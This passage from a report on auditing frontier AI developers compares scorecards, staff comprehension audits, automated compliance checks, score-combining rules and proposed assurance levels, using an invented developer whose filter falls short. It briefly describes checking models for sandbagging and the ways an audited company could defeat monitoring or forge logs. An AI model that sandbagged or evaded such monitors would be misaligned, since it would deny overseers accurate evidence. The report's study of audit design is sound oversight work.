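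These scores are based on published text, so a developer can score well on a rule it breaks. Larkfield's rule that the committee may not approve a weak filter is clear and firm, and it would score well on the criterion for go/no-go decisions, even though the committee broke it. Stelling and colleagues describe a real case in which xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Conversely, a careful company that publishes little scores badly.

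They also did not grade the quality of the processes developers promised. A developer can earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model ever reaches it. The researchers say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work, which would more or less amount to an audit.

The ranking has two smaller limitations. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

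### Whether reviewers agree

One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This is a sensible way to reach a considered score, but it can't show how much two reviewers working alone would have differed, and the study reports no agreement statistic. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung had warned that criteria this hard to measure objectively might produce inconsistent scores.

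Small disagreements between reviewers could change which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point. If a second reviewer had scored Anthropic one level lower on its coverage of known risks, at 25% instead of 50%, its total would have dropped by 1.25 points and it would have lost its lead. It would take many such changes to close the gap between these two companies and Cohere.

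Scores differ more between scorecards. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard of frontier developers, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's index also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since the other scorecards also count things like safety research and model cards. That is probably right, but it means a "governance score" depends heavily on which documents the reviewer agreed to read.

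An audit that scores documents should have two people score at least some of the criteria independently and should publish how often their scores matched. Publishing the reasons for the scores also helps, and the twelve-developer study is a good model for this.

### Questioning the people who approved the work

A signature shows that somebody approved a change, but it is weak evidence that they understood it, and it gets weaker as AI systems write more of the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked at code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Among changes with no detected AI use, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of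 their earlier rate. For changes with traces of AI use, comments fell to 36% of that rate.

An auditor who counted approvals would have seen no change in the first group. Comments per line are a crude measure of attention, since people may now submit longer and more routine code. The researchers call the decline only suggestive.

One proposal is to examine staff on their own work. An auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, either at random or because something looks wrong, and prepares without telling the team. The team is then called to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, with too little notice to cram. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. The auditor judges what they understood when they approved it.

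Somebody on the team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process the team followed, but good familiarity with the experimental results is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no laboratory could meet that requirement.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a bad result.

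A small audit programme can miss infrequent failures, just as a run of clean test trials can. If 25% of the team's work would fail an audit, seventeen random audits a quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the chance is only about 58%, and raising it to 99% would take 90 audits. When failures are rarer, Bodkin and colleagues suggest using warning signs, such as thin review comments, to choose which cases to audit.

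The scheme has not been tried in practice, and its designers say that the grading rubrics are immature. It needs auditors who know the field as well as the staff do, and few such people are independent of the developers. Letting the team answer collectively is also a weakness, because the person who explains the work well may not be the one who approved it. Even so, the method would suit Larkfield's committee, where an auditor could fairly ask anyone who voted on the strength of the 97% figure which version of the filter it describes.

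### Automated checks

Software can do some of the reading. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turned parts of the EU's AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run before, during and after a system's release. They tested the checks on two business systems. A team of lawyers and engineers had spent 72 hours manually auditing the first, an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day, and had confirmed eight problems. The automated checks found the same eight in 18 hours of labour, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software flagged. On the second system, a generator of marketing text, both methods found the same four problems.

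A saving of 75% is plausible for this kind of work, but the comparison is narrow. The manual audit served as the answer key, so the software was not penalised for missing problems that the lawyers and engineers had also missed. Paul and Nandy give no count of false alarms. Somebody also had to write the 43 checks first. The checks left out organisational duties such as quality management, which take up much of a governance review, and neither system was a frontier model.

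*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) is more informative about errors. The study comes from Vanta, a company that sells compliance software, and concerns SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to report on a company's security controls. It scored 16 programs written by two Claude models against yes-or-no criteria, giving 216 judgements in all. A pattern matcher, which searches the code for telltale phrases, passed 157 items. The count after checking by hand was 169, and a separate AI grader that did not know which model had written each program passed 172.

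The pattern matcher and the AI grader disagreed on 27 items, and in 21 of them the pattern matcher was the harsher. They agreed on 87.5%, which sounds better than it is. Both passed most items, so they would have agreed on about 63% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, gives the share of the remaining room for agreement that two raters actually fill:

κ = (0.875 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634) ≈ 0.66

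This figure compares two pieces of software, so it is no guide to how well human reviewers agree.

The pattern matcher often marked down careful engineering. It failed a program that set its backup period through a variable with an acceptable default, because the matcher required a literal number. It also flagged a rule that blocked open network access as though the rule granted it. It made the opposite mistake when it passed a later program, by a third model, that would delete a database outside production without a final backup. The program set that option through a condition, so the forbidden phrase never appeared.

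The reviewer checked every failure by hand but only some of the passes, so how many other bad items passed is unknown. The list of things to look for affected the results even more. An initial list of four dangerous practices found no real flaws in the 16 programs. After the researchers added five more classes, the same files yielded three serious flaws, including one that could let an outsider run code on the server. The researchers tested a deliberately crude matcher and no commercial product, so the error rates don't apply to better tools, but the results of those tools would also depend on the list.

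Checks like these are awkward for anyone who wants to weight testing against documentary review. Larkfield's filter settings are a document when the auditor reads them and part of the system when the server loads them. The Vanta researchers never ran the code they scored, which makes their work closer to reading, though the object was software. Paul and Nandy go further and take the pass mark for a test from the developer's paperwork:

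required pass rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)

If Larkfield claims in its documentation that the filter blocks 97% of harmful requests, and the rule tolerates a one-point drop with a floor of 95%, the filter must block at least 96% to pass. It fails if it blocks 93%. If Larkfield had claimed only 95%, the filter would have needed to block only 95%, so the rule gives developers a mild reason to claim less.

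One of the eight chatbot findings is just as hard to classify. The operator rebuilt the chatbot's reference library every week without reassessing the risk. The software detected this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the library with the one on record, a documentary check. The evidence that this mattered came from a test of 500 fixed questions, in which the chatbot's rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over three rebuilds. An auditor who scores testing and documents separately could justify putting the finding under either, but entering it under both would count the same lapse twice.

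## Ways of combining the two results in one score

An auditor who has a test score and a document score for each developer still needs a rule for combining them. Take three invented developers, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Developer | Test score (T) | Document score (D) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 65 |

Developer A has effective safeguards but poor documentation. Developer B's documentation is better than its safeguards, and Developer C is fair at both. Any of the three can rank first, depending on the rule for combining the two results.

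### The weighted average

The usual rule multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

S = wT + (1 − w)D

The weight on testing, w, can be any number from 0 to 1. In theory, an auditor could derive w from probabilities, but a common shortcut is to ask experts to divide 100 points between testing and documentary review. Certification schemes in other sectors publish their weights.

With w = 0.6, A scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70, while B and C both score 68. With w = 0.5, B leads with 70, ahead of C with 67.5 and A with 65. A and B tie when

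40 + 50w = 80 − 20w, so w = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

A committee choosing between 55% and 60% for testing may think it is settling a detail, but here it is picking the winner.

No weight gives C the highest score. C comes closest at w = 4/7, where it scores 67.9 and A and B both score 68.6. Two more points on documents would put C ahead at that weight, but a weighted average includes no bonus for balanced results.

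The rule also allows compensation, which means that a high score on one component can offset a low score on the other. At w = 0.6, each test point makes up for 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 document points. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) warns that weights in an average act as rates of exchange, although people usually choose them as measures of importance. The rate stays the same however low a score falls. If A stopped keeping release records and its document score fell from 40 to 10, its combined score would drop 12 points to 58, and a perfect test score would recover 6 of those points.

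A strong filter can reasonably make up for a thin risk register, but not for missing records of which filter was running at a given time, because without those records the test score applies only to the version the auditor tested.

### Rules that limit compensation

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

G = T<sup>w</sup> × D<sup>1−w</sup>

At w = 0.6, C now leads with 68.0, followed by B with 67.3 and A with 65.1. A needs a testing weight above about 0.66 to come first. The trade-off between test and document points now depends on the scores, so losing a point lowers a developer's combined score more in an area where it is already weak. At equal weights, A would need about 2.25 more test points to offset the loss of one document point, compared with one under the ordinary average. The OECD handbook notes that this gives low scorers a stronger incentive to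 improve their weakest areas.

The geometric mean weakens compensation but doesn't eliminate it. It is an ordinary average of logarithms, and Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that averages of transformed scores still allow compensation on the transformed scale. The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. If a scheme set 93% as the worst value for Larkfield's filter, the filter's 93% would score zero. If that were the whole test score, Larkfield's combined score would also be zero, even with perfect records.

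The lowest-component rule allows no compensation at all:

S = min(T, D)

If each developer's combined score is the lower of its two results, C ranks first with 65, ahead of B with 60 and A with 40. This rule needs no weights, but it assumes that 65 on tests is as good as 65 on documents. If the test scale is harsher, tests will nearly always decide the result. The rule also ignores the higher score, so a developer with 65 on both components ties with one that has 65 and 100.

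A minimum requirement keeps the average but fails any developer that scores too low on either component. With a minimum of 50 on each, developer A fails and the others keep their scores. Above the minimum, a high score on one component can still offset a lower score on the other, but this does less harm. The drawback is that the one-point difference between 49 and 50 can decide whether a developer fails, and the uncertainty in the scores is often larger than that.

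In *CAGE-1*, Sure (2026), an independent author, proposes a minimum of this kind for AI agents used in business. Sure uses a scale from 0 to 4 and says an agent should reach at least 3 on every high-risk dimension before deployment. Documented behaviour earns a 2 and behaviour that software enforces earns a 3, so documents alone are never enough. In one of Sure's invented cases, an agent is about to pay a supplier $75,000 although company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The written policy earns a 2. To score higher, the company needs software that stops the payment.

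An evidence cap limits the document score when there is no evidence that people follow the documents. If the cap is c, the document score becomes min(D, c). Suppose B's document score of 80 comes from well-written policies with no records showing that people follow them, C's logs support its document score of 65, and the cap is 50. At w = 0.5, B's combined score drops from 70 to 55 and C ranks first.

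| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, w = 0.6 | 70 | 68 | 68 | A |
| Weighted average, w = 0.5 | 65 | 70 | 67.5 | B |
| Geometric mean, w = 0.6 | 65.1 | 67.3 | 68.0 | C |
| Geometric mean, w = 0.5 | 60 | 69.3 | 67.5 | B |
| Lowest component | 40 | 60 | 65 | C |
| Weighted average, w = 0.6, minimum of 50 | Fail | 68 | 68 | B and C |
| Weighted average, w = 0.5, B's documents capped at 50 | 65 | 55 | 67.5 | C |

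The OECD handbook also describes methods that use only the order of the scores. These suit an index with many components. With only two, the component with the larger weight would decide every comparison, so at w = 0.6 the document scores would matter only as a tiebreaker.

### Stated weight and effective weight

Suppose an auditor scores a large group of developers and gives tests and documents 50% each. The test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the document scores have one of 5, and the two are uncorrelated. Their contributions to the variance of the final score are

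tests: 0.5² × 20² = 100

documents: 0.5² × 5² = 6.25

Test scores therefore account for 100/106.25, or about 94%, of the variance in the combined score. Although the auditor announced equal weights, the published ranking is very close to a ranking by test score.

That 94% is the effective weight of testing. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the general definition, which comes from work on psychological testing in the late 1960s:

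effective weight of tests = cov(S, wT) / V(S)

Here cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and V is the variance.

A small spread in document scores is plausible, since the twelve framework totals that Stelling and colleagues published have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Converting everything to a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't solve the problem, because scores on the same scale can still have very different spreads. The spread also depends on the anchors. Raising the worst value for a filter from 80% to 90%, with the best value still at 99%, more than doubles the gap in points between any two filters that stay on the scale. This would raise the effective weight of testing without changing its stated weight.

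Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final score. (The paper puts the other two at 1.6% each, but the shares have to add up to 100%, so the correct figure is 11% each.)

Correlation between measures also changes how much each one influences the final score. In the dean's second case, all three measures have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Those two each explain 66% of the variance in the final score, and publications explain only 23%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The same thing could happen in an audit that gives a third each to testing, policy review and staff interviews. If companies with good policies also tend to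 interview well, the two documentary components will influence the score much more than testing.

Effective weights can be negative. In the example with standard deviations of 20 and 5, developers might tend to resemble A and B, strong on one component and weak on the other. If the correlation were −0.5, the effective weight of testing would rise to 108% and that of documents would fall to −8%. For this reason, Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio, which is the average share of the variance in the final score that would disappear if one component were fixed. It can't be negative, and it also works when the relationship between a component and the final score isn't a straight line.

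An auditor could try to correct the stated weights. When the components are uncorrelated, weighting them in inverse proportion to their standard deviations gives them equal influence. In the example, this means 20% for tests and 80% for documents, which makes each document point worth four test points. Few people would defend that ratio on safety grounds, and the weights would change whenever a new developer joined the group. When the components are correlated, the correction may be impossible. Paruolo and colleagues studied six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that correlations often prevented any set of non-negative weights from producing the importance the designers had stated.

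In an audit of Larkfield alone, each extra point on the document review still adds exactly half a point to the combined score when the two results are weighted equally. Effective weight matters only if the auditor plans to rank Larkfield against other developers or set its pass mark from their results.

### How the AI Safety Index averages its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, relies mainly on public information, so the index is a scorecard rather than an audit. Like an audit, though, it has to combine test results with documents.

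Test results affect the score most directly in the Current Harms domain, where four of the nine indicators are sets of safety benchmarks. The other five include watermarking, user privacy and military use. The remaining domains are scored mostly from documents such as policies, research papers and the reports companies publish with their models. Even the Risk Assessment domain, which covers how well companies test for dangerous capabilities, depends on what companies and outside testers have disclosed.

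The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five of the nine replied. It added their answers to the evidence for the relevant indicators. Completing the survey is itself one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, so a company that ignored it could score lower both on that indicator and on the ones its answers would have supported.

Seven outside experts then assigned letter grades in the domains they knew best, and could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important within each domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total. If every reviewer weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, the four benchmarks among them would make up 4/9 × 1/6, or about 7%, of the overall score. That share would rise to about 17% if the reviewers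 considered only the benchmarks in that domain. Nobody outside the process can calculate the real weight, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The summer 2026 results use the American scale, on which a C is worth 2.0, a C+ is worth 2.3 and an F is worth 0:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
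|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
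| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Letting high domain grades offset low ones has a large effect on the overall grades here. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, but its B+ for information sharing helped raise its overall grade to a C+. If each company's lowest domain grade were its overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail.

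The ranking also depends on how much Current Harms counts. Z.ai beats Meta in that domain, C- to D-, but finishes well behind it overall. If the other five domains are weighted equally, the published scores imply that Current Harms would have to count for somewhere between 38% and 49% of the total before Z.ai overtook Meta.

Existential safety has the narrowest range of grades, from D+ to F, so it does little to separate the companies. A domain in which nearly every company does badly has a low effective weight, even if it is the most important one.

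The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. At Larkfield, it would have seen the release policy but not the server log that contradicted the minutes. Giving documents less weight would reduce the effect of such errors on the overall score but wouldn't correct them.

### Letting the weakest stage decide

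Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reject averaging. Their method, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an AI system one of four ratings:

- 1: the assessors did not have enough access to evaluate it.
- 2: they had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline industry expectations.
- 3: it meets the baseline but does not show best practice.
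- 4: it meets best practice.

The assessors divide a system's life into five stages, from deciding what it is for to monitoring it in use. They split these stages into 41 subcategories and give each subcategory one mark for process and one for outcomes. They base the process mark on interviews and the outcome mark on artifacts such as data, code, models and experimental results. This split resembles the one between documentary review and testing, although the assessors can read many of the artifacts without running anything.

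Each mark is lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. A single lagging mark holds the whole stage to a 2, and a single basic mark holds it to a 3. The lowest stage rating then becomes the overall rating. (The rule applies to subcategory ratings "for both process and output", which most likely means that a low mark on either is enough.)

Suppose an assessor applied this to the three invented developers by dividing the 100-point scale into four equal bands. A's 40 on documents would count as basic, so A would get a 3. B and C have no score below intermediate, so both would get a 4 and the rating wouldn't distinguish between them.

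With 82 marks, one mistake can decide the result. If assessors wrongly gave a lagging mark 1% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a sound system would have a 56% chance of receiving at least one. Under the rule, assessors therefore need to recheck any mark that would settle the overall rating, and this need grows with the number of items marked.

The separate rating for access is the most useful part of the method. If C refused to show its logs, it would drop from a 4 to a 1, so a developer gains nothing by hiding a bad record. But the access rating is the lowest point on a scale that otherwise measures quality, and a reader could easily mistake a 1 for a judgment of the system's quality. It can also hide what the assessors did learn, since an excellent system and a dangerous one both get a 1 if a single record is missing. To reduce that problem, the report template also includes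 a rating for each stage and the marks for each subcategory.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that tags business documents and another that helps allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts about it. They describe this as early testing. They did not apply the method to a frontier AI developer, where assessors would probably have much more trouble getting access.

### Capping what a policy can earn

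Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, use evidence caps to assess the privacy of AI features built into phones and computers. Their rubric has five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 3:

| Evidence | Highest level it can support |
|---|---|
| A policy statement or a broad setting | 1 |
| A design or configured control for the specific feature | 2 |
| An enforced control, with protected audit records, tests of what it should block, and repeat tests after updates | 3 |

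A score of 0 requires evidence that a control is absent or that the facts contradict the claim. If that evidence is missing, the entry is "undetermined".

Larkfield's written release rule would earn at most a 1. The minutes and the server log contradict it, so the auditor could lower the score to 0. If Larkfield had withheld both records, the result would be undetermined, which looks better than a 0. A scheme that borrows this rubric should therefore not pass a developer with an undetermined result on anything important. Chung and Badhe partly address this, because one important unknown makes the label for the whole feature undetermined.

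An undetermined result can't be averaged either. If A's document score were unknown, its weighted average at w = 0.6 could be anywhere from 54 to 94. Publishing that range would be honest and would show how little the test score alone narrows the combined score.

The two researchers, who work at Google, used public documents to apply the rubric to four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Of the 20 results, 11 reached level 1, three reached level 2 and six were undetermined. None reached level 3, because the documents lacked the test evidence it requires. The results therefore reflect the available evidence and don't measure how well the features protect people.

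Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Microsoft's Recall received identical scores on all five dimensions, but for different reasons. On data retention, Apple's score was based on a specification that the service doesn't keep requests, and Microsoft's on an inventory of what Recall stores and for how long. Chung and Badhe call a numeric label a lossy summary. They add that the levels are not evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 2 to 3. Using a weighted average treats those steps as equal.

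If a scheme scores tests separately but also caps a document's marks until tests confirm the document, a good test result raises both the test score (T) and the document score (D). Testing then counts for more than its stated weight. An auditor can avoid this by lifting the cap when records show that staff followed the policy, and counting test results only in T.

### One number or a profile

The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between people who want a single figure and people who prefer to stop at separate indicators. Supporters of a single figure say it can capture something real about performance and attracts more attention than a table of results. A buyer or insurer choosing between two developers also has to weigh tests against documents somehow. A single score with a published weight at least lets others see and challenge that choice, while someone reading separate scores may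 apply a weight without noticing.

Opponents object mainly that the weights are arbitrary. The invented example lends this objection considerable support, since moving w from 0.5 to 0.6 changes which developer ranks first. A single score can also hide a serious failing and make it harder to see what needs fixing. B and C both score 68 at w = 0.6, but B needs better safeguards, while C needs to improve on both measures.

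Equal weights also affect what developers choose to improve. Twenty more points on documents raise the combined score as much as 20 more points on tests, and policies are quicker to improve than filters, so a developer that wants a better grade will probably start with the paperwork. Evidence caps reduce this incentive, and a profile that shows both scores makes it easier to spot when a developer has improved mainly its documents.

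A scheme can publish a single score along with its component scores. The OECD recommends making an index easy to break down into its parts and testing how far the results change under other reasonable weights and methods. For the three developers, this test would show that A leads the weighted average when w is above 4/7 and B leads when it is below. An auditor without a good reason to choose a weight on one side of 4/7 should report that the ranking of A and B is unresolved.

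A release decision doesn't need a combined score. Larkfield's filter missed the 95% mark, and its committee approved the model too early. If the scheme sets one minimum requirement for technical testing and another for documentary review, the auditor can fail Larkfield on either finding without weighing one against the other.

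## Assurance levels proposed for frontier AI audits

A combined score of 70 rates the developer's performance without showing how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading thoroughness separately. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions.

On 15 January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). Some of the proposal's other contributors work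 at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in audits becoming deeper and more common.

An assurance level classifies the audit, whereas many other tiers classify the developer or its models by size or risk. For example, Illinois applies its audit duty only to developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue, and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold applies to its most dangerous models. A company in the highest risk tier could still receive an AAL-1 audit, the shallowest kind.

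Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum assurance level for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest that the most advanced companies could be defined as those that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. The levels don't change the weight of testing by developer tier, as a scheme might by counting testing for 50% at most developers and 70% at the riskiest.

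### Abstraction errors

An accurate test can still give a false impression of a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and treats the result as if it described the whole. They describe four kinds, all of which could occur at Larkfield:

- **Portfolio blindness:** the auditor tests the public chatbot, but Larkfield also supplies one large customer with a version that has no filter.
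- **Configuration drift:** Larkfield loosens the filter a week after the audit. The model is the same, but the 93% no longer applies.
- **Non-compositional safety:** the parts are safe separately but not together. The filter passes ten harmless-looking requests, and an AI agent assembles the answers into something dangerous.
- **Boundary mismatch:** Larkfield protects its customer interface well but stores the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) carelessly. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the filter.

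Auditors can draw wrong conclusions from documents in the same way. If the release committee considers only public launches, its minutes could be perfect and still omit a model that only Larkfield's staff use. Weighting testing at 70% instead of 50% would not prevent any of these errors.

The proposed remedy is to audit the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. Hardware matters partly because unexplained use of computing power may point to a model the auditor has not been told about. Governance evidence also helps the auditor judge how far to trust other evidence, for example by showing who wrote a document and what they stood to gain.

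### The four levels

Black-box access lets an auditor send a model inputs and study its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal workings, and grey-box access falls in between.

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model | Organisation chart, written statements, some internal information about the audited system | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
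| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to key systems, sample logs, records of computing use | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
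| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspection of weights, data and deployments | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they set the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, and they acknowledge that their cost estimates are very rough. METR used $400,000 worth of model access in its OpenAI inquiry, which is two-thirds of the largest AAL-1 budget. SecureBio's four days with Astra would have been too short even for AAL-1.

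At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities and makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards. She can switch off the classifiers that block certain requests and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. She also reads the documents the company provides and interviews key staff about who reports to whom, but she largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. This should reveal dangerous capabilities that appear under standard test methods, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its other documents. It can miss capabilities that take more skill to draw out, staff who ignore the written rules, and deliberate concealment. At Larkfield, she would find that the filter blocks 93% of harmful requests, but she would probably accept a signed statement that the committee had seen a figure of 97%.

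An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, compares a statistical signature of the model she examined with that of the model customers use, and checks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). For organisational evidence, she reads release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, then asks staff how they make decisions in practice. At Larkfield, repeating the test would show that the 97% figure is outdated, and the records would show the early approval.

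AAL-2 audits should catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that her samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving her, so she could miss a forged log or a model trained in secret. In the running example, Larkfield's auditor had some AAL-2 evidence, but two days in the office was far too short for an AAL-2 audit.

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, can examine anything, and reviews training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. Software monitors the models' behaviour for changes. Auditors also track what the company's chips are doing (compute accounting), which should expose any large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor. A company could still defeat this audit by compromising the monitoring tools, colluding with others or using hardware tampered with before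 delivery.

AAL-4 is for agreements between parties that expect each other to cheat, such as one between the United States and China on AI safety. Auditors would use hardware attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographic evidence of what it is running, and would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They would also inspect sites unannounced, offer rewards to whistleblowers and attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses. These measures are meant to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. A company might still cheat in a way nobody had anticipated, or find a flaw in the cryptography.

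AAL-3 and AAL-4 are difficult largely because the auditor has to establish that nobody has left anything out. Someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature with only a small change.

The lists of what each level can detect are based on expectations, not measurements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared, so nobody could have measured their detection rates. A good way to test the lower levels would be to plant known faults in a company's systems and records, then compare how many the auditors find at each level.

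### What the levels do in place of weights

A higher assurance level requires more evidence from both technical testing and documentary review, but the level descriptions do not give either a percentage weight. An AAL-2 audit has to last months and include grey-box access, extensive internal documents, some continuous monitoring and interviews in several departments. These are minimum requirements for the evidence, not for the company's results. If Larkfield gave its auditor full access to the model but barred her from talking to staff, the audit would not meet the AAL-2 description, however good her tests were.

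An assurance level describes how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions, whether or not they favor the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so readers would learn little from a press release announcing an AAL-3 audit unless it also gave the conclusion.

The auditor reports the assurance level, the scope, her conclusions and reservations, her reasoning and her recommendations. She also lists anything she excluded and explains why, including any refusal of access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, meaning that she may hold the refusal against the company.

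Ranking developers or setting a pass mark still requires a rule for combining scores with assurance levels. Suppose developer A scores 70 in an AAL-1 audit and developer B scores 68 in an AAL-2 audit. B's score depends less on the company's own statements, but the levels provide no way to decide whether that outweighs A's two-point lead. At best, an auditor can report both the score and the level.

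The levels also leave auditors some room to choose how they mix tests and documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes that review as based mainly on responses to detailed assumptions, without direct inspection of the underlying sensitive evidence. That is closer to documentary review than to the black-box testing in the AAL-1 description. METR staff contributed to the AAL proposal, so this classification was not entirely independent.

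Giving each conclusion its own level would be clearer than giving the whole audit one level. Larkfield's auditor, for example, might reach AAL-2 on the filter but only AAL-1 on whether the weights are safe from theft.

### Levels of compliance review

A compliance review has a narrower purpose. An outside reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, divide the evidence into four tiers:

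- **Structural** evidence shows how the company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes and public statements.
- **Procedural** evidence shows how it turns those intentions into procedures. It includes process documents, internal reports and approval emails.
- **Operational** evidence shows what staff do from day to day. It includes interviews, observed meetings and walkthroughs of a task from start to finish.
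- **Technical** evidence comes from the models and infrastructure. It includes evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

They then suggest three packages, which companies can mix:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
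| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | Check a short list of controls | Check a detailed list of controls |
| Response to failures | No delay to the company's plans | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a wider set of key areas complies |

Controls must be specific enough for a reviewer to mark each one yes or no. For example, if the aim is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, the controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threat model every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random sample of the controls for each aim.

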